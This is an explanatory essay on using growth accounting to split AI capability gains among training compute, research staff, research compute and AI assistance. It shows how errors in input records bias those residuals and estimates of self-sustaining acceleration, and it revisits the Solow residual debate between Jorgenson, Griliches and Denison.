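# How measurement error in compute and headcount biases the attribution of AI progress

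## How AI progress is divided between inputs and a residual

Growth accounting is a method for explaining why an output grew. The analyst multiplies each input's growth rate by a weight and subtracts the total from the output's growth rate. The remainder is called the residual. Economists have applied the method to whole economies since Robert Solow's 1957 study of the United States, and they usually interpret the residual as technical progress. Researchers now apply the method to AI models, with the models' capability as the output and computing power and research staff as the inputs. They attribute the residual to better algorithms or, more recently, to help from AI systems in the research itself.

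The accounting for AI progress has two steps. The analyst first compares growth in capability with growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and attributes the growth that compute doesn't explain to algorithmic progress. The analyst then compares algorithmic progress with growth in research staff and in the computing power researchers use for experiments. The analyst may credit what remains to AI assistance, so the estimate of AI assistance is a residual calculated from another residual.

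Forecasters need to separate progress that comes from more chips and staff from progress that AI systems produce, because the first slows when spending slows, while the second could speed up further progress. Safety rules can also depend on this distinction. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary risk framework, a doubling in the pace of AI progress crosses a threshold only if automated research, rather than extra headcount or compute, plausibly caused much of the doubling.

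### Log growth rates

The arithmetic is easiest in log growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors. A quantity that triples in a year has a log growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Doubling gives 0.69, a tenfold rise gives 2.30, and no change gives zero.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, which on the log scale is ln 3 + ln 3 = 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20. A footnote in Anthropic's policy uses the same figures to explain that doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. The ninefold gain then becomes 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold, and its logarithm doubles from 2.20 to 4.39.

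### Step one: from effective compute to algorithmic progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's methods needed for the same result, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With last year's methods as the baseline, a training run of 10²⁵ operations using this year's methods has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

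Cunningham and colleagues look at the training time needed to match the text-prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55, which is 0.94 a year over seven years, so efficiency grew about 2.5 times a year.

Write E for effective compute, T for training compute, A for algorithmic efficiency, and g( ) for the log growth rate of whatever stands in the brackets. Since E = A × T, the growth rates add:

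g(E) = g(T) + g(A)

and algorithmic progress follows by subtraction:

**g(A) = g(E) − g(T)**

Nobody observes E directly. A laboratory can count the operations in a training run, but it has to infer from the model's performance how many operations the run was "worth". Researchers do this with a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because models soon score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which sets out the method behind the index, addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one common scale, using a technique from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. The method assigns each model a capability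 and each benchmark a difficulty, and an S-shaped curve links a model's capability to its expected score on each benchmark. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both models' tests.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. Cunningham and colleagues convert points into effective compute by regressing index scores on the logarithm of training compute, which gives about 6.5 points per log unit. At that rate, the 20 points between the two models correspond to 3.1 log units, or about 22 times as much effective compute. Stretching the scale would change the 20 and the 6.5 by the same factor, so their ratio would stay the same.

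Some estimates do the subtraction without an exchange rate. One method is to fix a level of capability and measure how much less compute it takes to reach it each year. Effective compute then stays constant, so g(E) is zero and g(A) is the rate at which T falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay on how researchers measure these gains, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. The essay also gives an example that holds compute constant instead of capability. Training gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as training GPT-3, released years earlier, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With g(T) at zero, the whole improvement counts as growth in A, which the essay estimates at 2 to 5 times a year.

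The term "algorithmic progress" needs some care, because subtracting only training compute leaves everything else in the residual, including new architectures, cleaner training data, synthetic data, and better ways of refining a model after its main training. Epoch AI's essay argues that better data may account for most of this residual, and prefers the term "software progress".

The equation also assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI and the economy, makes the same assumption, and its introduction lists it as a limitation. Cunningham and colleagues consider the simple product misspecified because experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped large runs more than small ones. They sketch an extreme alternative in which capability, in units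 of effective compute, equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If good algorithms are already so plentiful that T is smaller than A, capability equals T², and tripling training compute raises it ninefold. The subtraction g(E) − g(T) would then show a threefold gain in algorithms even though they had not improved.

### Step two: from research effort to AI assistance

Algorithms improve because someone or something works on them. Research effort, R, combines the inputs to that work into one quantity: staff (S), research compute (C), meaning computing power for experiments and discarded runs, and AI labour (M), the research work that AI systems do. Its growth is a weighted average:

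g(R) = u·g(S) + v·g(C) + w·g(M), with u + v + w = 1

Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending, following a standard argument from economics. If the last dollar a laboratory spent on chips did more for research than the last dollar it spent on salaries, the laboratory would move money from salaries to chips until the two were equal. At that point, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Laboratories surely misjudge this to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still reflect what the laboratory believes each input is worth, which provides some basis for the weights, though a weaker one.

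Research effort and algorithmic progress can grow at different rates. The return to research, r, is g(A) divided by g(R) when both grow steadily. This ratio comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a simple form of the model, A improves each year by R^λ × A^(1−β), where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires λ·g(R) = β·g(A), so r = λ/β.

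To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and put the growth of staff and of research compute at about threefold a year too. This gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1.10/1.10 = 1. The weights on staff and compute don't affect this result, because both inputs grow at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues leave out AI labour because its share of spending was probably still small, particularly in the years the 2024 estimate covers.

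With r fixed from a period when AI systems did little research, the second subtraction gives AI assistance in a later period:

**w·g(M) = g(A)/r − u·g(S) − v·g(C)**

The left side is the part of the growth in research effort that comes from AI labour. The analyst takes r from earlier years because computing it from the same years, using only staff and research compute, would make those two inputs account for all the progress and leave a remainder of zero, whatever the AI systems had done. The equation is exact only when growth is steady. After a sudden jump in research effort, algorithmic progress takes time to settle, so the subtraction can put AI's contribution in the wrong year.

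In principle one could measure AI labour directly, from what laboratories spend on running AI systems for research and from how capable those systems are. Cunningham and colleagues propose this and found almost no data for it. They quote a statement by OpenAI in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but they still did not know the spending shares that the equation needs. So AI assistance comes out of subtraction. Putting the first equation into the second shows how much subtraction:

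w·g(M) = [g(E) − g(T)]/r − u·g(S) − v·g(C)

The table shows both steps for one year. The figures are invented for illustration, with r set to 1 and AI labour at a tenth of research spending.

| Quantity | Growth factor | Log growth rate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (index up 14.3 points) | 9× | 2.20 | | |
| Training compute | 3× | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
| *Algorithmic progress, the first residual* | 3× | 1.10 | | |
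| Staff | 2× | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Research compute | 3× | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| *AI assistance, the second residual* | | | | 0.27 |

AI assistance accounts for 0.27 of the 1.10, about a quarter of algorithmic progress. With a weight of 0.1, that implies AI labour grew about fifteenfold in the year.

The 0.27 may not be AI assistance, since the subtraction would leave the same number if researchers had hit on an unusually fruitful idea. Something like this may already have happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures had sped up compared with a straight trend from 2023 onward. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. A new kind of model can speed up progress whether people or AI systems did the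 research behind it.

### Assumed weights and estimated weights

The weights in these equations can come from outside the data or be estimated from it, and errors in the records affect the results differently in each case.

Growth accounting proper takes the weights as given, either from spending shares or from a modeller's judgement. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, with human and AI labour counted together. In logarithms, the exponents become weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The calculation needs data from only two dates. An error in the record of research compute enters the remainder multiplied by 0.45 but does not affect the weights, which may be poorly chosen for other reasons.

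A regression needs many observations, because it estimates the weights from the way inputs and output vary together. In the first step the analyst collects many models and fits an equation such as

index score = k + b·ln T + c·(release date) + error

Here k is a constant, b is the number of index points associated with one log unit of training compute, and c is the number of points that models gain each year at fixed compute. The estimate of algorithmic progress is c/b, which expresses that yearly gain in log units of compute. If some of the compute figures are wrong, the fit produces a different b and usually a different c, which changes the estimate for every model in the sample, including those whose compute was recorded accurately. Purely random errors tend to pull b towards zero.

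In practice, the two methods are often mixed. The first step gives T a weight of exactly 1 by definition, as in accounting, but calculates g(E) using an exchange rate of 6.5 points that was estimated by regression.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them with one of 13 language models. Merali regressed the time people took on the release date of their model and found that it fell by about 8.3% for each year of progress. A second regression, with training compute in place of the release date, gave a fall of about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute. Training compute grew roughly sixfold a year over the period, so Merali attributed 4.8% a year to compute and the remaining 3.5% to algorithms, calling this remainder "the Solow residual of AI production".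 Merali notes that it also includes users learning to work with the tools.

The 4.8% attributed to compute is uncertain, and so is the 3.5% left for algorithms after subtracting it. Merali reports a p-value of about 0.31 for the compute coefficient, which implies a standard error nearly as large as the coefficient. The data are therefore compatible with compute explaining none of the yearly gain or all of it. The estimate may also be biased. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression that leaves out the release date can assign some of the algorithms' effect to compute. In that case, 4.8% is too high and 3.5% is too low.

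## How an error in an input's growth rate passes into the residual

When the analyst fixes the weights in advance, simple arithmetic gives the effect of a bad input record. Suppose an input's true log growth rate is 1.50 and the records show 1.30. With a weight of 0.4, the analyst subtracts 0.52 where the correct amount was 0.60, and the missing 0.08 stays in the residual. In general,

**error in the residual = weight × (true growth − recorded growth)**

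Understating an input's growth rate raises the residual, and overstating it lowers the residual. Training compute has a weight of 1 in the first subtraction, so an error in its growth rate causes an equal and opposite error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Leaving out an input amounts to recording its growth as zero, so the residual absorbs the input's weight times its full growth rate. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026), a paper on estimating how far firms' prices exceed their costs, notes that production surveys often leave out proprietary software and informal labour. If returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, the bias is roughly the input's share of costs times the measurement error.

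The error is the same size whether the residual is large or small. An error of 0.2 is tolerable when estimated algorithmic progress is 1.10, but it would be most of an AI contribution of 0.27.

### Constant errors and changes in coverage

Records can badly misstate an input's level and still give its growth correctly. An input's coverage is the share of it that the records capture. If coverage of a laboratory's compute is 60% in both years, the logarithm of recorded compute is ln 0.6 plus the logarithm of true compute. The ln 0.6 appears in both years, so it cancels when the analyst takes the difference to get growth. An outside estimate that is always twice the truth also gives the correct growth rate.

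A change in coverage doesn't drop out:

**recorded growth = true growth + ln(coverage at the end ÷ coverage at the start)**

In an invented example, effective compute grows 13.5-fold in a year and recorded training compute grows 4.5-fold. Dividing the first by the second gives apparent algorithmic progress of 3x. But the laboratory is also expanding a stage of training that the records miss, so unrecorded compute rises from 10% of the total to 50%. Coverage therefore falls from 90% to 50%, and true compute grows by 4.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 8.1 times. Actual algorithmic progress is 13.5/8.1, or 1.67x. In natural logs, measured progress is 1.10, of which 0.51 is real and 0.59 comes from the fall in coverage.

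The error lasts only while coverage is changing, so it is easy to mistake for an acceleration. In the next table, effective compute grows 13.5-fold every year, and all true growth rates stay constant. The unrecorded share starts at 10%.

| Year | Unrecorded share at year's end | True compute growth | Recorded compute growth | True algorithmic progress | Measured algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
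| 1 | 10% | 8.1× | 8.1× | 1.67× | 1.67× |
| 2 | 50% | 8.1× | 4.5× | 1.67× | 3× |
| 3 | 50% | 8.1× | 8.1× | 1.67× | 1.67× |

An analyst at the end of year 2 would find that the log rate of algorithmic progress had more than doubled. Data from year 3 would show that the jump was temporary, but by then people may have acted on it.

Better compute records can hide a real acceleration in algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithmic progress rises from 1.67x to 3x in the same year that a laboratory's new disclosures raise coverage from 50% to 90%. The recorded growth factor for compute is then 1.8 times the true one, and the analyst again measures 1.67x. To avoid this, the analyst has to revise the earlier years' figures to match the new coverage before adding the new figure to the series.

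The share of an input that goes unrecorded may also change over time. If it rises by ten percentage points a year, from 10% to 50% over four years, it inflates measured algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.125 in the first year and 1.2 in the fourth. The factor grows because each ten-point loss is a larger fraction of what was still recorded. Algorithmic progress of a steady 1.67x a year would appear to accelerate from about 1.88x to 2x.

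Over any period, the total error depends only on coverage at the two ends. A fall in coverage from 90% to 50% adds 0.59 to a one-year estimate but only about 0.08 a year to a seven-year average. Long-run estimates can therefore tolerate gaps in the records that would make a comparison between this year and last year unreliable. Claims about a recent acceleration are the most exposed to this error because they rely on short periods. Coverage also matters on the output side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised an estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x.

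### Errors in the estimate of AI assistance

Write d( ) for the amount by which the records understate an input's log growth rate. In the calculation of AI assistance, the errors in training compute (T), staff (S) and research compute (C) add up:

**error in AI assistance = d(T)/r + u·d(S) + v·d(C)**

When the return to research, r, is 1 and research compute's weight, v, is 0.45, an error in the growth rate of training compute changes the residual more than twice as much as an equal error in the growth rate of research compute.

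The weight of 0.45 comes from Greenblatt's formula. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, uses the formula in a note on how much more Anthropic's researchers get done with AI. He calculates that tripling compute multiplies research input by about 1.6, since 3 to the power 0.45 is 1.64.

Suppose the records show that research compute grew 2.5-fold in a year when it really grew fourfold. They understate log growth by ln(4/2.5), or 0.47, and 0.45 times that is 0.21. The table completes the example, using invented figures for algorithms and staff and a return to research of 1.

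| | As recorded | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (3×) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Staff (2.1×), weight 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Research compute (2.5× or 4×), weight 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| *AI assistance, the remainder* | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Unrecorded research compute accounts for three quarters of the apparent contribution from AI. The overstatement looks larger still if the analyst expresses the result as a gain in researchers' productivity. To find how much AI multiplied the labour input, the analyst divides the residual by labour's weight of 0.55. The recorded figures give a multiplier of 1.66, and the true ones give 1.13.

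Omitting research compute completely would be worse. Kwa describes a possible two-year period in which compute grows eightfold and AI makes each researcher 3.52 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, the productivity gain doubles research input and the extra compute multiplies it by about 2.5, for a total increase of 5.1 times. Someone who knew that staff numbers hadn't changed but had no data on compute would credit AI with the entire increase.

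An error in an input's growth rate does less harm than these examples suggest if the same error was present in the earlier years used to estimate the return to research. The examples treat that estimate as correct. If the records also understated research compute's growth by 0.47 in those years, the estimated return would be 1 when the true return was about 0.84. The true calculation would then start from 1.10/0.84, or 1.31, and subtracting 0.41 and 0.62 would leave 0.28, the same result that the faulty records gave.

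The two mistakes cancel exactly only if algorithms improve at the same rate in both periods. If the log rate had doubled to 2.20 in the later period, the faulty records would have understated AI assistance by 0.21, even though they also understated an input. The direction of the bias therefore depends on when the records went wrong as well as by how much. A gap in coverage that opens after the calibration years makes AI's contribution look too large, while one that has been widening at a constant rate all along can make it look too small.

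A related difficulty arises when the analyst has data on total compute but needs separate figures for its uses. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, using equations that contain both training compute and research compute. The main model assumes that each use keeps a constant share of the total, so total compute can represent both. An appendix considers what changes without this assumption.

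Suppose instead that total compute quadruples while the share going to final training runs falls from 20% to 10%. Training compute doubles and research compute grows 4.5-fold. Using the fourfold figure for both overstates training compute's growth by 0.69 and understates research compute's growth by 0.12. The training error lowers the estimate of AI assistance by 0.69, and the research error, at a weight of 0.45, raises it by 0.05, so the estimate ends up 0.64 too low. If a laboratory shifted compute towards final training, the same method would overstate AI assistance.

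### Wrong weights

Weights that sum to 1 can't go wrong singly. If the analyst gives research compute 0.1 too much, staff get 0.1 too little, and the residual changes by

**weight error × gap between the two inputs' growth rates**

Too much weight on the faster-growing input lowers the residual, and too much weight on the slower one raises it. If both inputs grow at the same rate, the choice of weights does not affect the residual.

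*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how such errors arise in national accounts. Economists commonly set labour's weight equal to its share of income and give capital the rest. If they miss some forms of pay, labour's weight is too low and capital's is too high by the same amount. A laboratory's accounts could produce the same error if they left out wages paid in company shares.

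Greenblatt gives research compute a weight of 0.45. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use 0.67, the middle of a range from 0.59 to 0.75 that they guess from compute's share of research spending. For OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, they put the log growth rate at about 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Because compute's rate is 0.45 higher, replacing Greenblatt's weight with theirs raises the estimated growth of research effort by 0.22 × 0.45, or about 0.10. This is about half the error that came from recording fourfold growth in research compute as 2.5-fold, so at these growth rates a moderately bad compute record matters more than the choice between the two weights.

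### The return to research as a ratio

The return to research is a ratio of two growth rates, so an error in either rate scales the estimate, whereas an error in an input's growth rate shifts a residual by a fixed amount. If research effort grew 25% faster than recorded, the true return is 1/1.25, or 80%, of the estimate. Here "25% faster" refers to the log growth rate, so if the recorded rate is 1.10 (threefold growth a year), the true rate is 1.37 (nearly fourfold).

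An error in training compute changes measured algorithmic progress, which is the numerator of the estimated return. In the earlier example, measured progress was 1.10 and true progress was 0.51, so the estimated return would be more than double the correct value.

Forecasters care most about whether the return is above 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a gain in algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. If the return is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles research effort again, so progress speeds up without new chips or people. If it is below 1, each round brings a smaller gain than the one before. A small error can therefore move an estimate close to 1 from one side of that threshold to the other.

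Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes one such estimate for inference efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI systems do per unit of computing power used to run them. He divides growth in this efficiency, 0.92 a year, by growth in research input, 0.86, and gets 1.07. If research input grew only 7% faster than recorded, the result would be 1.

The 0.86 comes from staff counts alone. Tadepalli allows it to vary from 0.64 to 1.15, and that range alone moves the return from 1.44 down to 0.80. He also notes that the staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, while his main efficiency estimate runs from April 2024 to November 2025. If hiring was faster early in the boom, the denominator is too large for the period of the efficiency estimate.

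In his simulations, knowing the growth of research input exactly would remove 11% of the uncertainty about whether progress becomes self-sustaining, while knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45%. But the 11% reflects only uncertainty about staff growth, because his model leaves out computing power for experiments, as he acknowledges. Counting that computing power as a research input, with Ho and Whitfill's compute growth and weight, would give research-input growth of about 1.15 and a return of 0.80. His model also has a condition on how fast AI takes over new research tasks, where the baseline return is 3.45. Research-input growth is in the denominator of both returns, so raising it 25% above its baseline would lower them to 0.86 and 2.76.

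Ho and Whitfill do include research compute. Their inputs have a weighted growth rate of 1.15, so with algorithmic progress at 1.1 the return is 0.96. Replacing their weight of 0.67 on compute with Greenblatt's 0.45 raises the return to 1.05. A difference that changed the residual only modestly is enough to move the return across the threshold.

Deciding whose research to count can matter even more. AI companies also benefit from ideas developed at universities, where Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including these academic inputs would lower measured input growth and raise the estimated return. Erdil and colleagues argue more generally that narrow input measures in a new field often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate using the number of published papers on language processing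 and deep learning as the research input. Tadepalli lists their result for language models as 1.89, about twice the figure from company inputs, though the statistical methods also differ. More complete company data wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is partly about what to count as an input.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use the return to research to test whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In their test, a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort. The return to research determines how much that extra effort improves algorithmic efficiency, and each log unit of efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The acceleration sustains itself if the original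 point leads to more than one new point.

With a return of 1, the extra point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, which is 0.154 on the log scale, or roughly 15%. Threefold algorithmic progress adds 1.10 × 6.5, or about 7.1, index points a year and requires research-effort growth of 1.10 a year, so each point requires 0.154 of that growth. For progress to sustain itself, AI's own improvement has to supply this amount.

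Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI actually supplies a 9% gain per index point. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and they assume the gain was about zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ln 4 divided by 16 is 0.087. At this rate, one index point brings back about 0.56 of a point.

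Nine per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that a gain on human tasks raises research output by less, because labour is only one input. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, the same survey answer would imply about 5% per point.

If research effort really grew 25% faster than the 1.10 in the calibration, the return falls from 1 to 0.8 and the threshold rises to 1/(0.8 × 6.5), or 0.192. AI would have to raise research effort by about 19% per index point instead of 15%, so self-sustaining acceleration would be further away than in the published calibration.

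This result holds only if algorithmic progress stays at threefold a year and a log unit of efficiency still adds 6.5 points. Both figures depend on training compute records, so a general undercount of compute could change them along with research effort. Growth must also be steady, and the correction must apply to the years in which algorithmic progress was threefold. An AI-labour input that averaged 8% of research spending and grew a hundredfold in a year would be enough to raise research-effort growth by 25%, but if that happened in 2026, combining it with a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress would be wrong. The 9% must also stay fixed, but it would be too low if the missing research effort had come from AI systems, since each index point would then have added more effort than the survey suggests.

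An error in the other direction would have to be large to reverse the conclusion. With the 9% estimate, the condition holds only if the return exceeds about 1.78, which would require research effort to have grown by less than 1.86x a year rather than 3x. A broad measure that included slow-growing academic research might conceivably give a figure that low, but an ordinary mistake in company records probably wouldn't.

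The rate of algorithmic progress is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5x to 10x a year, some covering only initial training and others covering everything that goes into a model. In the table, research-effort growth stays at threefold and the index slope at 6.5.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Required gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
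| 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

At 10x, the 9% estimate would exceed the threshold. That combination looks doubtful because it implies that algorithms alone add 15 index points a year. The whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points, and that includes any contribution from extra training compute. Still, switching between published rates of algorithmic progress changes the threshold far more than a 25% error in research effort does.

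## Lessons from the Solow residual in economics

Economists ran into the same errors decades earlier, when they tried to explain the growth of national output. In a 1957 article, Robert Solow studied US output per hour worked, which roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. He multiplied the growth of capital per hour by capital's share of income and found that extra capital explained about an eighth of the rise. He credited the other seven eighths to technical change, a term he used for anything that changed how much a given quantity of inputs could produce, including improvements in workers' education.

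Moses Abramovitz's 1956 paper had found much the same over a longer period. Between the 1870s and the years around 1950, US output per head about quadrupled, while inputs per head rose by only about 14%. He called the unexplained part a "measure of our ignorance". Later economists tried to reduce it by correcting the data.

### Jorgenson and Griliches

In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) proposed that the residual would be negligible if output and inputs were measured accurately. They started with uncorrected figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965, then removed one type of error at a time. The table shows average annual growth in percent. At rates this low, 1% is almost the same as a log growth rate of 0.01.

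| Correction added | Output | Input | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Weights for combining goods and inputs | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Prices of investment goods | 3.59 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| Hours that capital and labour are in use | 3.59 | 2.57 | 0.96 |
| Differences between kinds of capital | 3.59 | 2.97 | 0.58 |
| Differences between kinds of labour | 3.59 | 3.47 | 0.10 |

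By the last row, inputs explain 96.7% of output growth, up from 52.4%. The columns don't subtract exactly because the original figures have small discrepancies. The paper's text gives input growth after the price correction as 2.19, but its summary table gives 2.12, which matches the paper's yearly index.

The price correction dealt with a problem in how statisticians measure buildings and machines. They divide what firms spent by a price index to get a quantity. For most buildings, the official index tracked wages and material costs rather than the price of the finished structure. When builders become more efficient, those costs rise faster than finished prices, so the index rises too fast and statisticians underestimate growth in the quantity of building. The official index rose by 50% between 1947 and 1959, while one based mainly on the prices of finished structures rose by 26%.

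A building is an output in the year a firm puts it up and an input in every year after that, so a price error affects both sides of the calculation. If the index overstates price growth by e, measured output growth falls by e times investment's share of output. Measured input growth falls by e times capital's share of income. The net effect is

**error in the residual = e × (capital's share of income − investment's share of output)**

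Capital's share of income was larger than investment's share of output in the United States throughout the period, so the faulty indices made the residual too high. In an economy that invests more than its capital earns, the same fault would make it too low. The formula holds only if investment and the price error have both been growing steadily. A new error lowers measured output at once but takes years to build up in the measured capital stock, so at first it lowers the residual in any economy.

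The next correction replaced the quantity of capital with an estimate of how long it was in use. Jorgenson and Griliches had no direct record of this, so they estimated it roughly by comparing the power that electric motors in factories consumed with the power the motors could have consumed. They also adjusted labour for hours worked. Together these changes took 0.45 points off the residual.

To allow for different kinds of capital, they weighted each asset by its annual rental cost rather than its purchase price. Ignoring taxes, the rental cost is the purchase price multiplied by the sum of the rate of return and the rate at which the asset wears out, minus any rise in its price. With a 10% return and steady prices, a dollar of machinery that loses 15% of its value a year has to earn 25 cents a year, while a dollar of land has to earn only 10 cents. The stock of equipment was growing and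 the stock of land wasn't, so the higher weight on equipment raised measured input growth and lowered the residual by another 0.38 points.

### Denison's objections

Edward Denison, a growth economist at the Brookings Institution, had put the residual at 1.37% a year for 1950–62. His *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969) examined why this estimate differed from Jorgenson and Griliches's, and found that the gap was partly due to the choice of years. Starting in 1945 gave the lowest possible figure, because wartime output was so unlike what followed and the end of price controls distorted the data. Starting in 1948 raised the fully corrected residual from 0.10% to 0.74% a year. Jorgenson and Griliches had reported 0.72% for a period starting in 1953, though they still concluded that productivity played only a small role.

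For the same years and the same part of the economy, Denison's residual was 1.38 and Jorgenson and Griliches's was 0.30. Their adjustment for the use of capital accounted for 0.58 of the gap. They had found that factory motors ran about 1.6% longer each year and assumed that all other capital and land followed the same trend, so they multiplied the 1.6% by the 36.2% weight of all capital and land. Denison called this assumption "truly magnificent in its implausibility", since it covered houses, farmland and stocks of unsold goods. Motor-driven factory machinery had a weight of at most 1.4% in total input, so running it 1.6% longer each year adds about 0.02 points to input growth, or about 0.03 if the weights include depreciation.

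The trend in the motor data was doubtful. For the years before 1954, it was measured from 1939, when the Depression had left many machines idle. Measuring from 1929 instead cut the growth of running time in that part of the series from 2.15% to 1.10% a year.

Denison's deeper objection was that the accounts may already include the source of longer running hours. A firm may have bought more reliable machines at a higher price, in which case the capital stock already includes the improvement. It may have hired more repair staff, whom the accounts count as labour. Average hours can also rise just because the mix of industries changes. In Denison's example, two industries each own $1 million of equipment and earn 10% on it. One runs its equipment for 120 hours a week and the other for 40. If the first industry's stock grows to $1.5 million and the second's shrinks to $500,000, the total stock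 and its contribution to output are unchanged, but the average running time rises, and the Jorgenson-Griliches method would record 25% more equipment input.

Denison thought at most 0.02 or 0.03 points of the 0.58 could be a real effect that the accounts had missed. Replacing 0.58 with 0.03 would alone raise the Jorgenson-Griliches residual for 1950–62 from 0.30 to 0.85.

Denison accepted their correction for the price of buildings, at least for business premises, but not their correction for the price of equipment. They had deflated spending on industrial machinery with a price index for household goods such as cars and appliances, arguing that statisticians adjusted that index for quality more often. Denison saw no reason to think the index tracked machinery prices.

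The two sides moved closer over the next few years. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2021), Jorgenson and Griliches revised their study and attributed much more of growth to productivity, though the argument about capital continued. They also stopped counting sales and excise taxes as income from capital. Denison had shown that including these taxes raised the weight on capital and land from 29.2% to 36.2%.

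Denison's own later figures still had a large residual. According to *Case of the Day*, a Reed College teaching page, US growth between 1948 and 1973 was 3.89% a year, of which he attributed 1.46 percentage points to labour, 0.77 to capital and 1.66 (about 43% of the total) to productivity.

Errors in the records had inflated the early residuals, but Jorgenson and Griliches removed more of the residual than the evidence justified. All five of their corrections lowered it. They left out a correction for changes in the age and sex of the workforce, which Denison estimated would have raised the residual by about 0.11 points. Anyone who sets out to show that a residual is zero, or that it is large, needs to look just as hard for corrections that would move it in the other direction.

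### The quality of labour

The largest correction in the 1967 paper, 0.48 points, was for differences between kinds of labour, and Denison largely agreed with it. Counting workers treats a new school leaver and an experienced engineer equally. Jorgenson and Griliches instead divided male workers by years of schooling and used relative pay to measure how much each group contributed.

Their figures for 1948 to 1952 illustrate the method. Men with at least four years of college earned 1.87 times the average, and their share of the workforce rose by 1.6 percentage points, which adds 1.87 × 1.6, or 3.0%, to labour input per hour. Men who left school after seven or eight years earned 0.81 times the average, and their share fell by 1.8 points, which subtracts 1.5%. Adding up all seven groups gives a rise of 2.5% over four years, or 0.62% a year, which is not included in a simple count of hours.

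Denison estimated that education raised the quality of labour by 0.75% a year in 1950–62, and Jorgenson and Griliches found the same figure despite differences in method. But Denison also estimated that the changing mix of ages and sexes lowered it by 0.15% a year. He measured productivity by pay, so the lower pay of women and young workers counted as lower productivity.

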